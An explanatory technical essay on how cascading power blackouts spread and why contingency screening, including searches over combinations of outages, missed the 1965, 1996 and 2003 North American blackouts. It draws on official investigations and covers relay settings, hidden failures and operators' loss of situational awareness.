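# Blackout investigations and the limits of searching for worst-case combinations of outages

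## How blackouts spread and what contingency screening checks

A cascading blackout is a loss of electricity over a wide area that begins with a few equipment failures and grows as each failure shifts load or stress onto other equipment, causing the next. The blackout of 14 August 2003 began in Ohio and hit an area of the United States and Canada with an estimated 50 million people, and some places waited four days for power, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). In November 2006, a disturbance in northern Germany interrupted supply to more than 15 million European households, according to the *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* by UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's transmission operators.

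Operators try to prevent cascades through contingency screening, which means simulating a list of contingencies, one after another, to see which would push the grid past its limits. NERC, which writes the reliability standards for North America, defines a contingency in its *Glossary of Terms Used in Reliability Standards* (2007) as the "unexpected failure or outage" of a grid component, such as a line, transformer or generator. Most entries on the usual list are single losses, but large blackouts tend to involve several. Since 2004, researchers have built algorithms that search for the most damaging combinations. The official investigations of past blackouts allow a rough test of whether such a search would have flagged the event beforehand, or whether the failure depended on something that no search over outages could have found.

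### How power moves when a line is lost

Power flows through a grid along all available paths, dividing among them in inverse proportion to their impedance, which is roughly their resistance to alternating current. Operators cannot choose its route without control devices that are too expensive for general use. When a line goes out of service, the power it carried shifts immediately to the remaining paths, again according to their impedance.

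Losing one line can overload another even when the remaining lines have enough total capacity. Suppose three parallel lines carry 900 megawatts (MW) between two cities, each can carry 500 MW, and the third has twice the impedance of the other two. The flows are then 360, 360 and 180 MW. If one of the 360 MW lines drops out, the other low-impedance line carries 600 MW and the high-impedance line carries 300 MW. The two remaining lines can carry 1,000 MW in total, but one is 100 MW over its limit while the other is 200 MW under. Showing that a grid can withstand the loss of a line therefore requires computing the flows, not just adding up spare capacity.

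Heat is the main limit on how much power a line can carry. Current warms the metal, which expands and makes the line sag. If the line sags too close to a tree, electricity jumps the gap and causes a short circuit. A line rating is the largest flow a line is allowed to carry, and most lines have at least two ratings, one for normal use and a higher one for short emergencies. An overloaded line usually does not fail at once, so operators have some minutes to lower the flow, mainly by changing how much each power station produces.

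A grid must also keep voltage and frequency within limits. Motors, transformers and heavily loaded lines consume reactive power, the part of an alternating current's energy that sustains electric and magnetic fields. Reactive power supports voltage but does not travel far under heavy load, so a city short of local supply can suffer a voltage collapse even when there is plenty of generation elsewhere. Frequency depends on the balance between generation and demand across the whole interconnected grid. If demand exceeds generation, frequency falls, and if it falls far enough, automatic equipment disconnects blocks of customers to keep power on for the rest.

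### Relays and the course of a cascade

A protective relay measures current and voltage and automatically opens a circuit breaker to disconnect a component when the readings look like a fault, often within a fraction of a second. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), which sets operating rules for the European Union's transmission grids, requires operators to use such equipment to "automatically prevent the propagation of disturbances". It usually does, but when a relay disconnects a healthy line because the line is heavily loaded, that load shifts to neighbouring lines. This can happen many times in a cascade.

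Heavy load at low voltage can give a line relay the same reading as a distant fault. Many line relays divide voltage by current to get an apparent impedance, Z = V/I, and trip when Z falls below a setting. A short circuit lowers Z because voltage is low and current is high. Power is roughly voltage times current, S = V × I, so Z can also be written as V²/S. If the load rises by 20 percent and the voltage sags by 10 percent, Z falls to 0.81/1.2, or about 68 percent of its earlier value, without any fault. Engineers call a trip caused this way load encroachment. Zone 3 relays, backup settings that reach far beyond their own line and trip after a short delay, are the most prone to it. A relay may also have a hidden failure, a defect or wrong setting that nobody notices until another event exposes it. Engineers were already studying hidden failures before 2003.

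Cascades often start slowly and end fast. At first, lines overload, sag and trip one by one over minutes or hours, and each loss increases the load on the remaining lines and lowers the voltage. Then relays begin to trip lines within seconds of each other. Generators fall out of step and their protection systems disconnect them. The grid breaks into islands, some with too much generation and some with too little, and the blackout stops where an island's generation matches its demand. Instability can develop within a few cycles of the current (each one sixtieth of a second in North America), so operators can usefully intervene only during the slow phase. UCTE concluded that nothing could have stopped the European grid from splitting in 2006 once the lines began to trip.

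No sharp line separates a local overload from a cascade. *LV Planning Criteria* (2020), from the American transmission company ITC Holdings, treats a simulated event as a cascade if, for instance, three or more further elements trip after the first contingency. It also calls accurate simulation of a cascade "extremely difficult".

### What operators see

A control room receives thousands of measurements, some of them late, missing or wrong. Software called a state estimator turns them into a consistent picture of the grid, showing which components are in service, how much power each line carries and what the voltages are. This picture is the base case, the model from which the simulated outages start. The screening program then removes one component, recomputes the flows and voltages, compares them with the limits, restores the component and moves on to the next.

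In North America, transmission operators and the regional reliability coordinators above them must assess the grid at least every 30 minutes, using tools such as real-time contingency analysis, according to an overview by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The European regulation sets the interval at 15 minutes.

Contingency screening depends on the base case. To reconstruct the state of the grid at 3:05 p.m. on the day of the 2003 blackout, the Task Force's investigators spent thousands of hours matching their model to recorded values at more than 1,500 places in the grid. Control room operators have only minutes to assess the grid's state. In 2021, staff of FERC, the American federal energy regulator, and NERC reviewed how operators carry on after they lose data or tools. ReliabilityFirst's *Real-time Assessments* (2021), a set of slides on that review, includes the questions of how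 an operator tells a data problem from a model problem and when the state estimator's results are no longer reliable. Both questions are hard to settle in a control room because bad data and a bad model can produce the same odd number on the screen.

### The N-1 criterion

Screening checks whether a grid meets the N-1 criterion, under which the loss of any one of the N components in service must not start a cascade. The NERC policy in force in 2003 required grid operators to run their systems so that "instability, uncontrolled separation, or cascading outages" would not follow from "the most severe single contingency". The current version, in NERC's *System Operating Limits Methodology for the Operations Horizon*, took effect in April 2024. It covers the loss of a single generator, transmission circuit, transformer, shunt device (such as a capacitor bank that supports voltage) or pole of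 a direct-current link. After each such loss, flows must stay within emergency ratings and voltages within emergency limits, and there must be no instability, cascading or uncontrolled separation.

The European wording differs slightly. After a contingency, the elements still in operation must be "capable of accommodating the new operational situation without violating operational security limits". Each operator draws up its own list of contingencies, which can include what the regulation calls exceptional contingencies, meaning several simultaneous losses with a common cause. An operator must add an exceptional contingency when weather or operating conditions make it significantly more probable, or when its impact would be high. The list need not include events that the operator classes as "out-of-range". European N-1 can thus cover the loss of two lines on one tower if the operator has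 listed it. Operators need not meet the criterion while they are switching equipment or preparing a remedy, or, unless a member state decides otherwise, where the consequences would stay local.

Under both regimes, operators must restore N-1 after every loss. The 2003 policy gave them at most 30 minutes to make the grid able to withstand the next-worst contingency. Under the European text, the damaged grid becomes the new starting point. A grid run this way can lose many components in a day without trouble, as long as the losses come one at a time and operators restore N-1 before the next one.

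North American planners, who work years ahead, must also study some multiple losses. NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements* requires that the grid not cascade if one line fails, operators readjust the grid, and a second line then fails, though some customers may lose supply. If the second line fails before operators readjust the grid, the two losses count as an "extreme event". Planners must study the extreme events they expect to be most severe. If a simulation shows a cascade, they must evaluate ways to make it less likely or less harmful, but they do not have to build anything.

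One reason to check only single outages is that two at once are unlikely. Suppose each line trips once a year on average. The chance that a given line trips in a given half-hour is 1 in 17,520, and the chance that two given lines both do is about 1 in 307 million if their failures are independent. But failures are not always independent, since a single lightning strike can take out two lines on the same towers. Such common-cause failures, in which several components fail for one shared reason, are far more likely than multiplying the separate odds would indicate. The Task Force likewise called losses within one area "likely to be interdependent rather than random". For this reason, operators in a few places, such as dense cities, run the grid to withstand two losses at once.

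### Combinations, and why nobody can try them all

An N-k search looks for sets of k simultaneous outages that would cause a large failure. Ideally, it returns minimal trigger sets, which are sets of initial failures that start a cascade but would not if any one of the failures were left out. If losing lines A and B is enough, reporting that losing A, B and some line 500 kilometres away is also enough adds little. A grid that meets the N-1 criterion has no minimal trigger set of size one, at least according to its model. An additional outage sometimes reroutes power and relieves a line that would otherwise have overloaded, so a search cannot assume that every larger set is worse.

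The obvious method is to simulate every combination, and it fails on the numbers. The Task Force's model of the eastern North American grid had more than 43,000 buses (the points where lines, generators and loads meet) and 57,600 transmission lines. The number of ways to choose k lines out of n is n!/(k!(n−k)!). For the lines alone, at an assumed one millisecond per simulation, this gives:

| Lines lost at once | Combinations | Time at one millisecond each |
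|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57,600 | 58 seconds |
| 2 | about 1.66 billion | 19 days |
| 3 | about 3.2 × 10^13 | about 1,000 years |
| 4 | about 4.6 × 10^17 | about 15 million years |

Checking every pair of outages within the European interval of 15 minutes would take some 1,850 processors working in parallel, which is a large but plausible number. Checking every triple would take about 35 million. These figures assume one millisecond per case, which is optimistic for any simulation that follows relays and voltages through a cascade, and they leave out generators and transformers. Even with months to spend, investigators tested only somewhat more than 800 contingencies on their base case, and found no violation of a line or voltage limit.

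Nearly all of the 1.66 billion pairs are harmless because the two lines are too far apart to affect each other much. The algorithms published since 2004 are meant to use this fact to find the few dangerous pairs without checking all the others.

### Three lines and 900 megawatts

A three-line grid, small enough to check by hand, shows the benefits and limits of a wider search. Lines A, B and C are identical and share 900 MW, so each carries 300 MW. Each can carry up to 500 MW.

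1. One line fails. Whichever it is, the other two carry 450 MW each, which is below 500. The grid meets the N-1 criterion and the screen correctly reports a pass.

2. Two lines fail before anyone can react. The last one has to carry 900 MW, fails as well, and the power is gone. Single-outage screening misses this and an N-2 search finds it at once: the minimal trigger sets are A with B, A with C, and B with C. Protection against them has a price. The three lines can carry 1,000 MW if they need to survive one loss, but only 500 MW if they need to survive two.

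3. Now somebody has set a relay on line C to trip at 420 MW. On an ordinary day C carries 300 and nothing looks wrong. Then A fails, B and C go to 450, the relay disconnects C, and B is left with 900. A single outage has blacked out the grid, yet the screen still reports a pass, because it compares 450 with the rating of 500 and contains no relay. Searching over more outages does not repair this. An N-2 search on the same model would list A with B as dangerous and miss that either of them alone is enough. Plain single-outage screening would catch the problem if the model held the real relay setting.

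4. The relay is correct again, but line A is already out of service and the operator does not know. B and C carry 450 MW each. The base case still has three lines, so when the program simulates the loss of B it puts 450 MW on A and 450 on C and reports a pass. On the real grid, losing B puts all 900 on C.

The faulty relay closely resembles one involved in the European disturbance of 2006. UCTE found that the flow on one German line was so close to the relay setting at one end that a small change set off the cascade. NERC's planning rule now requires simulations to include the tripping of components "where relay loadability limits are exceeded", which would cover the relay on line C if the planners had its true setting.

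The hand calculation oversimplifies the case of the missing line. Meters on B and C would show 450 MW where the model expects 300, and a state estimator might fail to reconcile the two, leaving the operator with no screening result. Something like this happened in Ohio in 2003, when the regional coordinator did not know that a line had gone out of service and its state estimator stopped producing usable results. A wider search also gives some protection, because a grid that can survive any two outages in the model can survive one when another has already happened unnoticed. However, that margin costs the same as before, and a second unnoticed outage would use it up.

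### Four questions for each blackout

The example separates several ways screening can go wrong, but a real blackout may combine them. To tell them apart, we ask four questions about each investigation.

1. Was the model's starting state the real one? If the base case contains a line that is out of service, or a rating that is wrong, every simulated outage starts from a grid that does not exist.

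2. Could the search choose the events that triggered the blackout? An N-2 search over lines can pick any two lines. It cannot pick four, and it cannot pick a planned switching operation or a generator that disconnects at low voltage unless someone has made these part of the search.

3. Did the model contain the mechanism that spread the failure? A model that knows only flows and ratings will not show a relay tripping below the rating, or a voltage collapse, however many outages it tries.

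4. Could anyone have acted on a warning? This depends on time, on authority and on what the remedy costs. An operator who knew about the 420 MW relay could have made the three-line grid safe again by cutting the flow by a little over 60 MW. With one line already missing, the cut would have to be 400 MW, which probably means disconnecting customers on the strength of a simulation, before anything visible has gone wrong.

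## Screening before 2003 and the first warnings about hidden relay faults

Engineers tested their plans against the loss of single components well before any rule required it. Willis and Schrieber, in a chapter on the power industry's traditional planning tools, date this method, called N-1, to the middle of the twentieth century and its efficient computer form to the late 1960s. The blackout of 9 November 1965 affected about 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario and led utilities to adopt common reliability criteria.

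### The relay at Niagara

The Federal Power Commission (1965), the American energy regulator of the time, took six days to find the cause of the November 1965 blackout, because nothing had visibly broken. A backup relay at the Sir Adam Beck No. 2 hydroelectric plant, on the Ontario side of the Niagara River, had disconnected a healthy line, one of five carrying power north to Toronto. The line's owner, Ontario Hydro, had set the relay in January 1963 to trip at about 375 MW, well below what the line could carry, because the relay also had to detect faults beyond the next switching point. Flows in 1963 were much lower than 375 MW, but by November 1965 the average flow on the line had reached 356 MW, and an ordinary fluctuation tripped the relay. Ontario Hydro's operating staff did not know the relay's setting.

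The other four lines tripped within about two and a half seconds. About 1,500 MW bound for Toronto surged into New York State instead, and the state's main transmission lines tripped about a second later. New York City had power until 5:28 p.m., twelve minutes after the first trip. The city's utility, Consolidated Edison, had about 1,100 MW of spare capacity on steam units that were already running, but they could not raise their output fast enough. The largest unit had about 350 MW in reserve and gained at most 110 MW.

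The Commission called the loss of all five lines at Niagara "unanticipated". The designers of another plant, on the St. Lawrence River, had considered the loss of its lines to Canada a reasonable contingency and had arranged for some generators to disconnect automatically. That plant kept supplying the factories around it. A planner who treats the lines leaving a power station as a group has only one extra case to run for that station, whereas searching through every set of five lines on a large grid would be impractical.

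The Commission recommended studies of more severe incidents and "close and frequent checks of relay settings". A three-volume report with 34 recommendations followed in 1967 (Friedlander, 1968, *Prevention of power failures*). Meanwhile, the industry set up regional reliability councils, the first of them in the Northeast in January 1966. Their members agreed on criteria for planning and operating the grid and pledged to observe them (IEEE Power & Energy Magazine, 2017). In June 1968 the utilities founded NERC, with nine regional organisations under it. Compliance remained voluntary. After a blackout in New York City in 1977, Congress allowed the federal government to propose voluntary standards, but the government never used that power, according to a chronology by NERC.

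### How a computer screens thousands of outages

By 1965, utilities already used computers in planning studies of conditions years ahead. In *The Adaptive Reliability Control System*, Dy Liacco (1967) set out a plan to bring such calculations into the control room of the Cleveland Electric Illuminating Company, in the part of Ohio where the 2003 blackout would begin. The computer would assess the grid's reliability under current conditions and determine what to change before the next fault. Dy Liacco called the normal operating state "preventive" to stress that an operator has work to do even when nothing is wrong.

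Control room operators have minutes to check thousands of contingencies, so the classic method is to run a rough calculation for all of them and an accurate one for a few.

It starts with a linear approximation known as the DC power flow. If we ignore resistance, the power on a line between points i and j is

P = VᵢVⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ) / x

where V is voltage, θ is the phase angle of the alternating voltage at each end, and x is the line's reactance, which makes up most of its impedance. The approximation sets every voltage to its nominal value and replaces the sine with the angle itself, so that in suitable units P = (θᵢ − θⱼ)/x. Power into each point must equal power out, which gives a set of linear equations that a computer can solve in one pass. The error in the sine is about half a percent at 10 degrees and almost 5 percent at 30. The more serious omission is voltage: a model that holds every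 voltage at its nominal value cannot show a voltage collapse, or the low voltage that makes a relay mistake load for a fault.

The second step finds the flow on each line l after the loss of line m, without solving the grid again:

new flow on l = old flow on l + d × old flow on m

Here d is the line outage distribution factor, the share of the power on the lost line m that moves to line l. If 1 MW is sent from one end of m to the other, a fraction a of it travels over l and a fraction b over m itself. To calculate d, we add a transfer T between the same two ends, chosen so that m carries exactly T. The extra transfer then accounts for all the power on m, and the rest of the grid behaves as if m were gone. This requires (old flow on m) + bT = T, so T = (old flow on m)/(1 − b). The flow on l rises by aT, which gives d = a/(1 − b). If b equals 1, line m is the only connection between its ends,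 and losing it splits the grid.

Suppose that the five Niagara lines were identical and shared the 1,500 MW equally, and that the power had no other path. Each line would carry 300 MW, a and b would both be 1/5, and d would be 1/4. After one loss, each remaining line would carry 300 + 1/4 × 300 = 375 MW, the relay setting that the Commission reported. Single-outage screening in 1965 would have calculated this flow, but it would have looked safe because the lines' capacity was considerably higher. Only a program that also stored the relay settings could have detected the problem.

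The factors depend on reactances and on which lines are in service, but not on the flows, so a computer can reuse them for hours. Each outage then takes one multiplication and one addition per line. However, an error in the base case spreads. If the model shows a line as in service when it is out, the factors for all the lines around it are wrong too.

Next the program ranks the contingencies. A common severity score squares the ratio of flow to rating on each line and adds up the squares, but this can be misleading. An outage that leaves ten lines at 80 percent of their ratings scores 6.4, while one that leaves a single line at 130 percent and nine at 50 percent scores only 3.9, even though only the second causes an overload. Raising the ratios to the eighth power instead ranks the second outage higher, with a score of 8.2 against 1.7. Changing the exponent does not help with an outage that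 mainly affects voltage, because a ranking based on linear flows may place it so far down the list that nobody simulates it properly.

The program solves the full equations, including voltage and reactive power, for the highest-ranked contingencies, and usually stops after several cases in a row turn out harmless. Even the full solution describes only the state of the grid after it has settled, assuming it does settle, and does not show the order in which relays act before then.

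Planners had separate programs for the first moments after a fault. According to an appendix to the Federal Power Commission's report, they usually studied the first second and the eventual steady state, because they expected any weakness to show up in one or the other. Generators and boilers respond during the period in between, which can last up to five minutes, and no program of the time could follow a disturbance exactly from start to finish. Much of New York City's struggle to raise generation in 1965 took place during that period.

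### The Western outages of 1996

The grid of western North America broke up twice in the summer of 1996. *Review of Recent Reliability Issues and System Events* (Hauer and Dagle, 1999) summarises the engineering reviews for the US Department of Energy. Hauer had worked on earlier efforts to correct the planning models that contributed to these failures, so he was not a neutral observer.

On 2 July a line from the Jim Bridger power station in Wyoming arced to a tree and tripped. A faulty relay then tripped the parallel line, and automatic controls shut down two 500 MW generators. Voltage sagged in southern Idaho, and the failure began to spread about 24 seconds after the fault. The grid split into five islands, and two million customers lost power. A breakup in December 1994 had followed almost the same path. On 3 July the sequence started again, apparently with the same tree and the same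 relay. Operators stopped the voltage from falling by disconnecting 600 MW of customers around Boise, and the tree was removed on 5 July.

An N-2 search on a model that included voltage would probably have listed the two Jim Bridger lines as a dangerous pair. Engineers could have learned the same thing from the 1994 breakup, but they had no remedy in place. The operators' success on 3 July shows that one was possible, though it had drawbacks.

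The second breakup, on 10 August, was harder to foresee. Over several hours, 500-kilovolt lines near Portland, Oregon, tripped after arcing to trees. The loss of another line at 3:42 p.m. forced power from Seattle to Portland onto a long detour across the Cascade Mountains and back. Five minutes later another line hit a tree, and defective relays began tripping generators at the McNary plant, eventually all 13. The same relays had wrongly tripped three McNary units on 2 July. Power swings between Canada and California grew until the main lines to California opened, and about 7.5 million customers lost power.

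Steady-state screening does not simulate swings, so trying more outages would not have revealed them. Programs that did simulate swings were little help, because the standard planning models could be "very unreliable predictors" of them. Hauer and Dagle think better tools might have given operators about six minutes' warning, but say the visible signs were not definite enough to justify emergency action under the policies of the time. They also suggest that some utilities might have changed their generation or transmission if they had known how many lines were out around Portland.

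Hauer and Dagle recall a speaker at a conference around 1980 who said that major disturbances in the eastern grid generally began with about six important facilities already out of service, usually for maintenance, and asked, "What utility ever studies N-6 operation of the system?" After August 1996, the western reliability council announced that members should operate the grid only under conditions that someone had directly studied. There are far too many combinations of six outages to study in advance, so Hauer and Dagle suggested planning over shorter horizons, ultimately with measurements from the grid itself. The six missing facilities are then part of the base case, and the program only has to search for the seventh loss, provided the base case is right.

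### Hidden failures and the region of vulnerability

By 1996 researchers at Virginia Tech and Cornell University had a theory that hidden failures explained why relays kept appearing in these accounts. A report for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, *Anatomy of power system blackouts and preventive strategies*, gives broken parts, unsuitable settings and wrong connections as examples. Tamronglak, Horowitz and colleagues (1996), in *Anatomy of power system blackouts*, call hidden failures the most troublesome failures of protection systems.

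A Zone 3 relay whose timer has jammed trips at once instead of after its delay. While the grid is healthy, the relay does nothing and the defect stays hidden. If lightning then strikes a line some distance away, the relays on that line clear the fault correctly, but the jammed relay also detects it and disconnects its own, healthy line, so the grid loses two lines to one fault. This can happen only if the fault lies within the relay's reach, an area called its region of vulnerability. *Analysis of power system disturbances due to relay hidden failures* (1994), a Virginia Tech dissertation, notes that the region's size depends largely on the relay's settings. It also proposes a vulnerability index, which ranks relays by how badly a false trip within the region would affect the grid's stability. In *Expose hidden failures to prevent cascading outages*, Phadke and Thorp (1996) wanted to use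 such an index to decide which relays should get digital equipment to supervise them.

The theory greatly narrows the search for double outages. If a fault on any one line could expose a bad relay on ten others, only 576,000 of the 1.66 billion pairs of lines in the eastern grid model could fail this way, and a computer could check them in about ten minutes at one millisecond each. These pairs are also among the likelier ones to fail, because the first loss leads to the second. The figure of ten is an assumption, and the real number could be higher or lower.

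A much-quoted statistic also comes from Phadke and Thorp, who report that protective relays were involved "in one way or another" in 75 percent of major disturbances. The figure is based on a study of significant disturbances that NERC reported from 1984 to 1988, but the abstract does not give the number of disturbances. Later papers tend to make a stronger claim. *Cascading Failures in Power Grids* (2022), for example, states that relay failures contributed to more than 70 percent of major disturbances. But a relay can be involved without having failed, since relays are designed to disconnect equipment. The sample also consists of disturbances that became serious, so it does not show how often a defective relay does no harm. The figure supports including relays in the models, but it is not an estimate of how many blackouts hidden failures cause.

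Hauer and Dagle reviewed disturbances from 1965 to 1998 and found that when a relay was at fault, the cause was more often settings unsuited to the conditions at the time than a neglected or outdated mechanism. Relay settings are on record, so a screening model can include them. There is no such record of a jammed timer, so a screening program can only simulate the consequences of an assumed one.

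### Why practice hardly changed

Part of the explanation is technical. Combinations of outages were too numerous to check, and relays were awkward to add even to a single-outage screen. Some relays respond to quantities that planners could not readily model, such as boiler pressure. Hauer and Dagle also describe the tools for coordinating relays over a wide area as "rather sparse". Researchers at Virginia Tech were still working on ranking hidden failures in April 2003, the date of Elizondo's *A Methodology to Assess and Rank the Effects of Hidden Failures*.

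Institutions probably mattered at least as much. According to Hauer and Dagle, engineers had already reported to the western council every technical problem it identified after August 1996. In 1990 the council had accepted a working group's advice to install monitors and check its models against measurements. But utilities that expected deregulation were cutting costs and deferring investment, and the council relied on their staff for most of its technical work. As experienced people left, it lost much of its knowledge of the problems. It also had no power to compel its members to act. Owners had a sound reason to set relays cautiously, because undamaged equipment returns to service sooner, while an unnecessary trip mostly harms others.

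NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* lists factors that the 2003 blackout shared with earlier ones, including those of 1965 and July 1996. The list includes lines touching trees, operators who could not visualise what was happening, and too little reactive power, but not relay settings.

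## The Northeast American blackout of 14 August 2003

Overgrown trees, a shortage of reactive power, relay settings and operators who could not see the state of their grid all contributed to the blackout of 14 August 2003. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reconstructed the afternoon from relay records, recorded telephone calls and simulations. From 3:05 to 4:06 p.m., lines failed one after another in northern Ohio, mostly on the grid of a single utility. In the next seven minutes, the failure spread across parts of eight American states and Ontario.

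### An area that imported more than half its power

The utility FirstEnergy supplied the Cleveland and Akron area, where customers were using 6,715 MW at 3:05 p.m. Local power stations produced about 3,000 MW, and transmission lines brought in about 3,900 MW, including a little to cover losses. The day was warm (31°C) but not extremely hot, and FirstEnergy's demand peaked about 1,100 MW below its record.

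Several sources of local support were out of service. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant had been shut since March 2002 on the regulator's orders, and a unit at the Eastlake plant had broken down the day before. FirstEnergy had also disconnected four or five capacitor banks for routine inspection, which utilities normally do outside the peak season. It had not classed the banks as critical, so it did not tell its neighbours they were out.

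Air conditioners use a lot of reactive power, and voltages fell as the afternoon went on. Soon after 1 p.m. a FirstEnergy operator began telephoning power stations to ask for more reactive power. At 1:31 p.m. the operator of Eastlake 5, a 597 MW unit on Lake Erie, tried to increase its output of reactive power. The unit's protection system detected more than the machine could sustain and shut it down, and Cleveland lost one of its main sources of voltage support. The grid still met the N-1 criterion, but the area had no spare generation left.

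### Two control rooms without a working picture

FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), had a state estimator and a contingency screening program but considered both unfinished. At about 12:15 p.m. the estimator's results stopped matching the measurements because the model included a line that was out of service. To find the problem, an analyst switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes. The analyst corrected the line's status, obtained a good screening result at 1:07 p.m. and went to lunch without switching the trigger back on.

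MISO staff noticed the problem at about 2:40 p.m., but by then the model contained another error. The Stuart-Atlanta line in southern Ohio had touched a tree and tripped at 2:02 p.m. The line was in the area of another coordinator, PJM, and its status did not reach MISO's model automatically. An engineer suspected the line, but a MISO operator wrongly said it was in service. MISO staff confirmed the outage by calling PJM about half an hour after the first of FirstEnergy's lines had failed. Screening worked again at 3:41 p.m., and automatic operation resumed at 4:04 p.m., two minutes before the cascade. The loss of the Stuart-Atlanta line had no significant effect on flows around Cleveland, but its incorrect status in the base case kept the estimator from solving.

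At FirstEnergy, alarm software alerted operators when a line tripped or a measurement passed a limit. Some time after 2:14 p.m. the software stalled while processing an alarm, and incoming data piled up until it overflowed. The server running the software failed at 2:41 p.m. and automatically transferred its programs to a backup. A backup can replace a broken machine, but this fault was in the software and moved with it. The alarm program was still stalled on the backup, which failed 13 minutes later.

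Computer staff restarted the main server at 3:08 p.m. Its diagnostics showed every process running, but the alarms were still frozen, and the staff did not check with the operators. The system was not designed to warn that the alarms themselves had failed, so the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy. When the neighbouring utility American Electric Power (AEP) called at 2:32 p.m. about a brief trip on a line the two companies shared, FirstEnergy's operator had no sign of it. AEP called again at 3:19 p.m. with confirmation from its relay and got the same answer. AEP then treated its own relay record as a "fluke".

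The measurements were mostly sound, and FirstEnergy's system kept collecting them and sending them to MISO and AEP. In a companion report of July 2004, NERC concluded that operators who knew the alarms had failed could have found the first line outage shortly after 3:05 p.m. on displays that still worked. FirstEnergy also had a state estimator and a screening program. The program had had problems since 1995, and staff were expected to run it by hand when they had doubts. The Task Force concluded from interviews that it was probably running that afternoon but that nobody looked at it. It remained unclear whether its data were accurate.

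### Three lines and three trees

Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m. FirstEnergy lost three 345-kilovolt lines that helped to supply Cleveland. None of them was above its emergency rating.

| Line | Time of final trip | Load as share of emergency rating | Time since previous loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harding-Chamberlin | 3:05:41 p.m. | 44% | – |
| Hanna-Juniper | 3:32:03 p.m. | 88% | 26 minutes |
| Star-South Canton | 3:41:35 p.m. | 93% | 10 minutes |

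The physical evidence for tree contact is strong. Under the Harding-Chamberlin line, where the wire hung 14.2 metres above the ground, investigators found the remains of a felled tree that had been at least 12.8 metres tall, with burn marks and part of its length missing. A tree-trimming crew saw the contact on Hanna-Juniper but reported it as a fault on a different line, which further confused the control room because that line was still carrying power. Star-South Canton touched a tree and reconnected itself at 2:27 p.m., while carrying less than 55 percent of its emergency rating. Each contact burned the branches back a little and let the line return to service, until it tripped for good at 3:41 p.m.

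Each line that tripped pushed more power onto the lines that remained. Most of Harding-Chamberlin's share went to Hanna-Juniper. When that line tripped too, the load on Star-South Canton jumped from 82 to 120 percent of its normal rating, still within its emergency rating. The extra current heated the wires and made them sag further. The Task Force attributed the failures to the trees rather than the sag, because all three lines were operating within limits that a properly cleared line should have withstood.

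Other control rooms had some of the information. At 3:36 p.m. MISO called FirstEnergy to warn of an overload that would follow if Hanna-Juniper tripped, but the line had already tripped four minutes earlier. AEP's contingency screening showed that Star-South Canton would be overloaded if another line, Sammis-Star, failed. AEP therefore asked PJM to arrange 350 MW of transmission loading relief, a procedure that cuts scheduled power trades. Most such requests are for 25 to 50 MW, so the operators stopped to check why this one was so large, and Star-South Canton tripped while they were discussing it.

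The relief would have achieved little in any case. The lines were mainly serving FirstEnergy's own customers, and only a small part of the load was power passing through to others. Once Star-South Canton was out, cancelling every trade across northeast Ohio that did not involve FirstEnergy would have reduced the flow on Sammis-Star by 59 MW, or 4 percent. Only disconnecting customers around Cleveland and Akron could have reduced the load substantially.

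### The relay on Sammis-Star

With the large lines out of service, power shifted onto the lower-voltage 138-kilovolt network. At 3:39 p.m. these smaller lines began to overheat, sag and short-circuit, and sixteen eventually failed. Customers in and around Akron using about 600 MW lost power. One line, Dale-West Canton, carried 160 to 180 percent of its normal rating for some 20 minutes before it sagged into a tree at 4:05:55 p.m. Two seconds later the Sammis-Star line tripped, cutting the last 345-kilovolt path into northern Ohio from the southeast.

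A Zone 3 relay disconnected the Sammis-Star line, although the line had not touched anything and there was no fault on it or nearby. Relays that measure apparent impedance have three settings. Zone 1 covers about 80 percent of the line and trips at once. Zone 2 covers the whole line and a little more, and trips after a short delay. Zone 3 is a backup that reaches much farther and waits one or two seconds, so that it acts only if equipment closer to a fault has failed to clear it. To detect such distant faults, Zone 3 has to trip at a higher impedance than the other two, which is why heavy load can set it off.

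According to the Task Force's figures, the line carried about 120 percent of its rated current just before the trip, and the voltage at the Star end was 90.8 percent of nominal. The apparent impedance was therefore roughly 0.76 times (0.908/1.2) its value at rated current and full voltage. At 3:05 p.m., when the line carried only 57 percent of its rated power at about 97 percent voltage, the impedance had been about 1.65 times that value. It had more than halved in an hour without any fault. The reactive flow was also almost ten times what it had been earlier in the day, which made the conditions look even more like a fault, because current into a real fault is mostly reactive.

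This was load encroachment, and the relay operated as set. In the next five minutes, another thirteen important lines in Ohio and Michigan tripped the same way. Several of the Michigan relays were nominally Zone 2, but engineers had set them to reach more than twice the length of their lines, with no added delay.

By 4:09 p.m. the main transmission paths into northern Ohio from the south and west had failed, so Cleveland and Toledo were drawing their power through Michigan. When the lines across Michigan and the last large line from Pennsylvania failed at 4:10 p.m., about 3,700 MW of power surged around the other side of Lake Erie, through New York and Ontario to Detroit. Generators fell out of step, the grid split into islands, and by 4:13 p.m. more than 508 generating units had shut down.

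The Task Force was certain that Zone 3 relays "greatly expanded and accelerated" the blackout, though it did not conclude that they caused it. If the relays had not tripped the overloaded lines, each line might have lasted another 20 or 30 minutes before sagging into something, and the grid would probably have stayed stable in the meantime. That could have given operators between 15 minutes and an hour to act. It is uncertain how much they would have done in that time, since FirstEnergy's operators had been unaware of the problem for most of the previous hour.

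### Not a voltage collapse

The Task Force rejected the term "voltage collapse" for the blackout, though many people used it. In a voltage collapse, low voltage reduces the reactive power that capacitors supply, which lowers the voltage further, until the grid can no longer hold a stable level. The reactive supply around Cleveland and Akron was just sufficient, and voltage dropped after each line loss and then settled at a lower level until the next. The first lines tripped because of trees and the later ones because of overload. The cascade then spread beyond Ohio through power swings between generators.

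A program that looked only for a voltage collapse would have been looking for the wrong event. But low voltage did help trip the relays, so a program that ignored it would have underestimated how close the Sammis-Star line was to tripping.

### What the studies had shown

At 3:05 p.m., just before the Harding-Chamberlin line became the first to fail, the investigators' model passed more than 800 contingencies, including the loss of that line. When the investigators removed the line and ran the list again, the model failed two contingencies. Losing Hanna-Juniper would have pushed another line, Star-Juniper, above its emergency rating, and losing the Perry nuclear plant would have overloaded two lines. With Eastlake 5 back in the model, all of these emergency overloads disappeared. However, an overload in a simulation does not establish that a blackout would follow. Hanna-Juniper did trip,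 but the Task Force does not list Star-Juniper among the lines that failed before the cascade.

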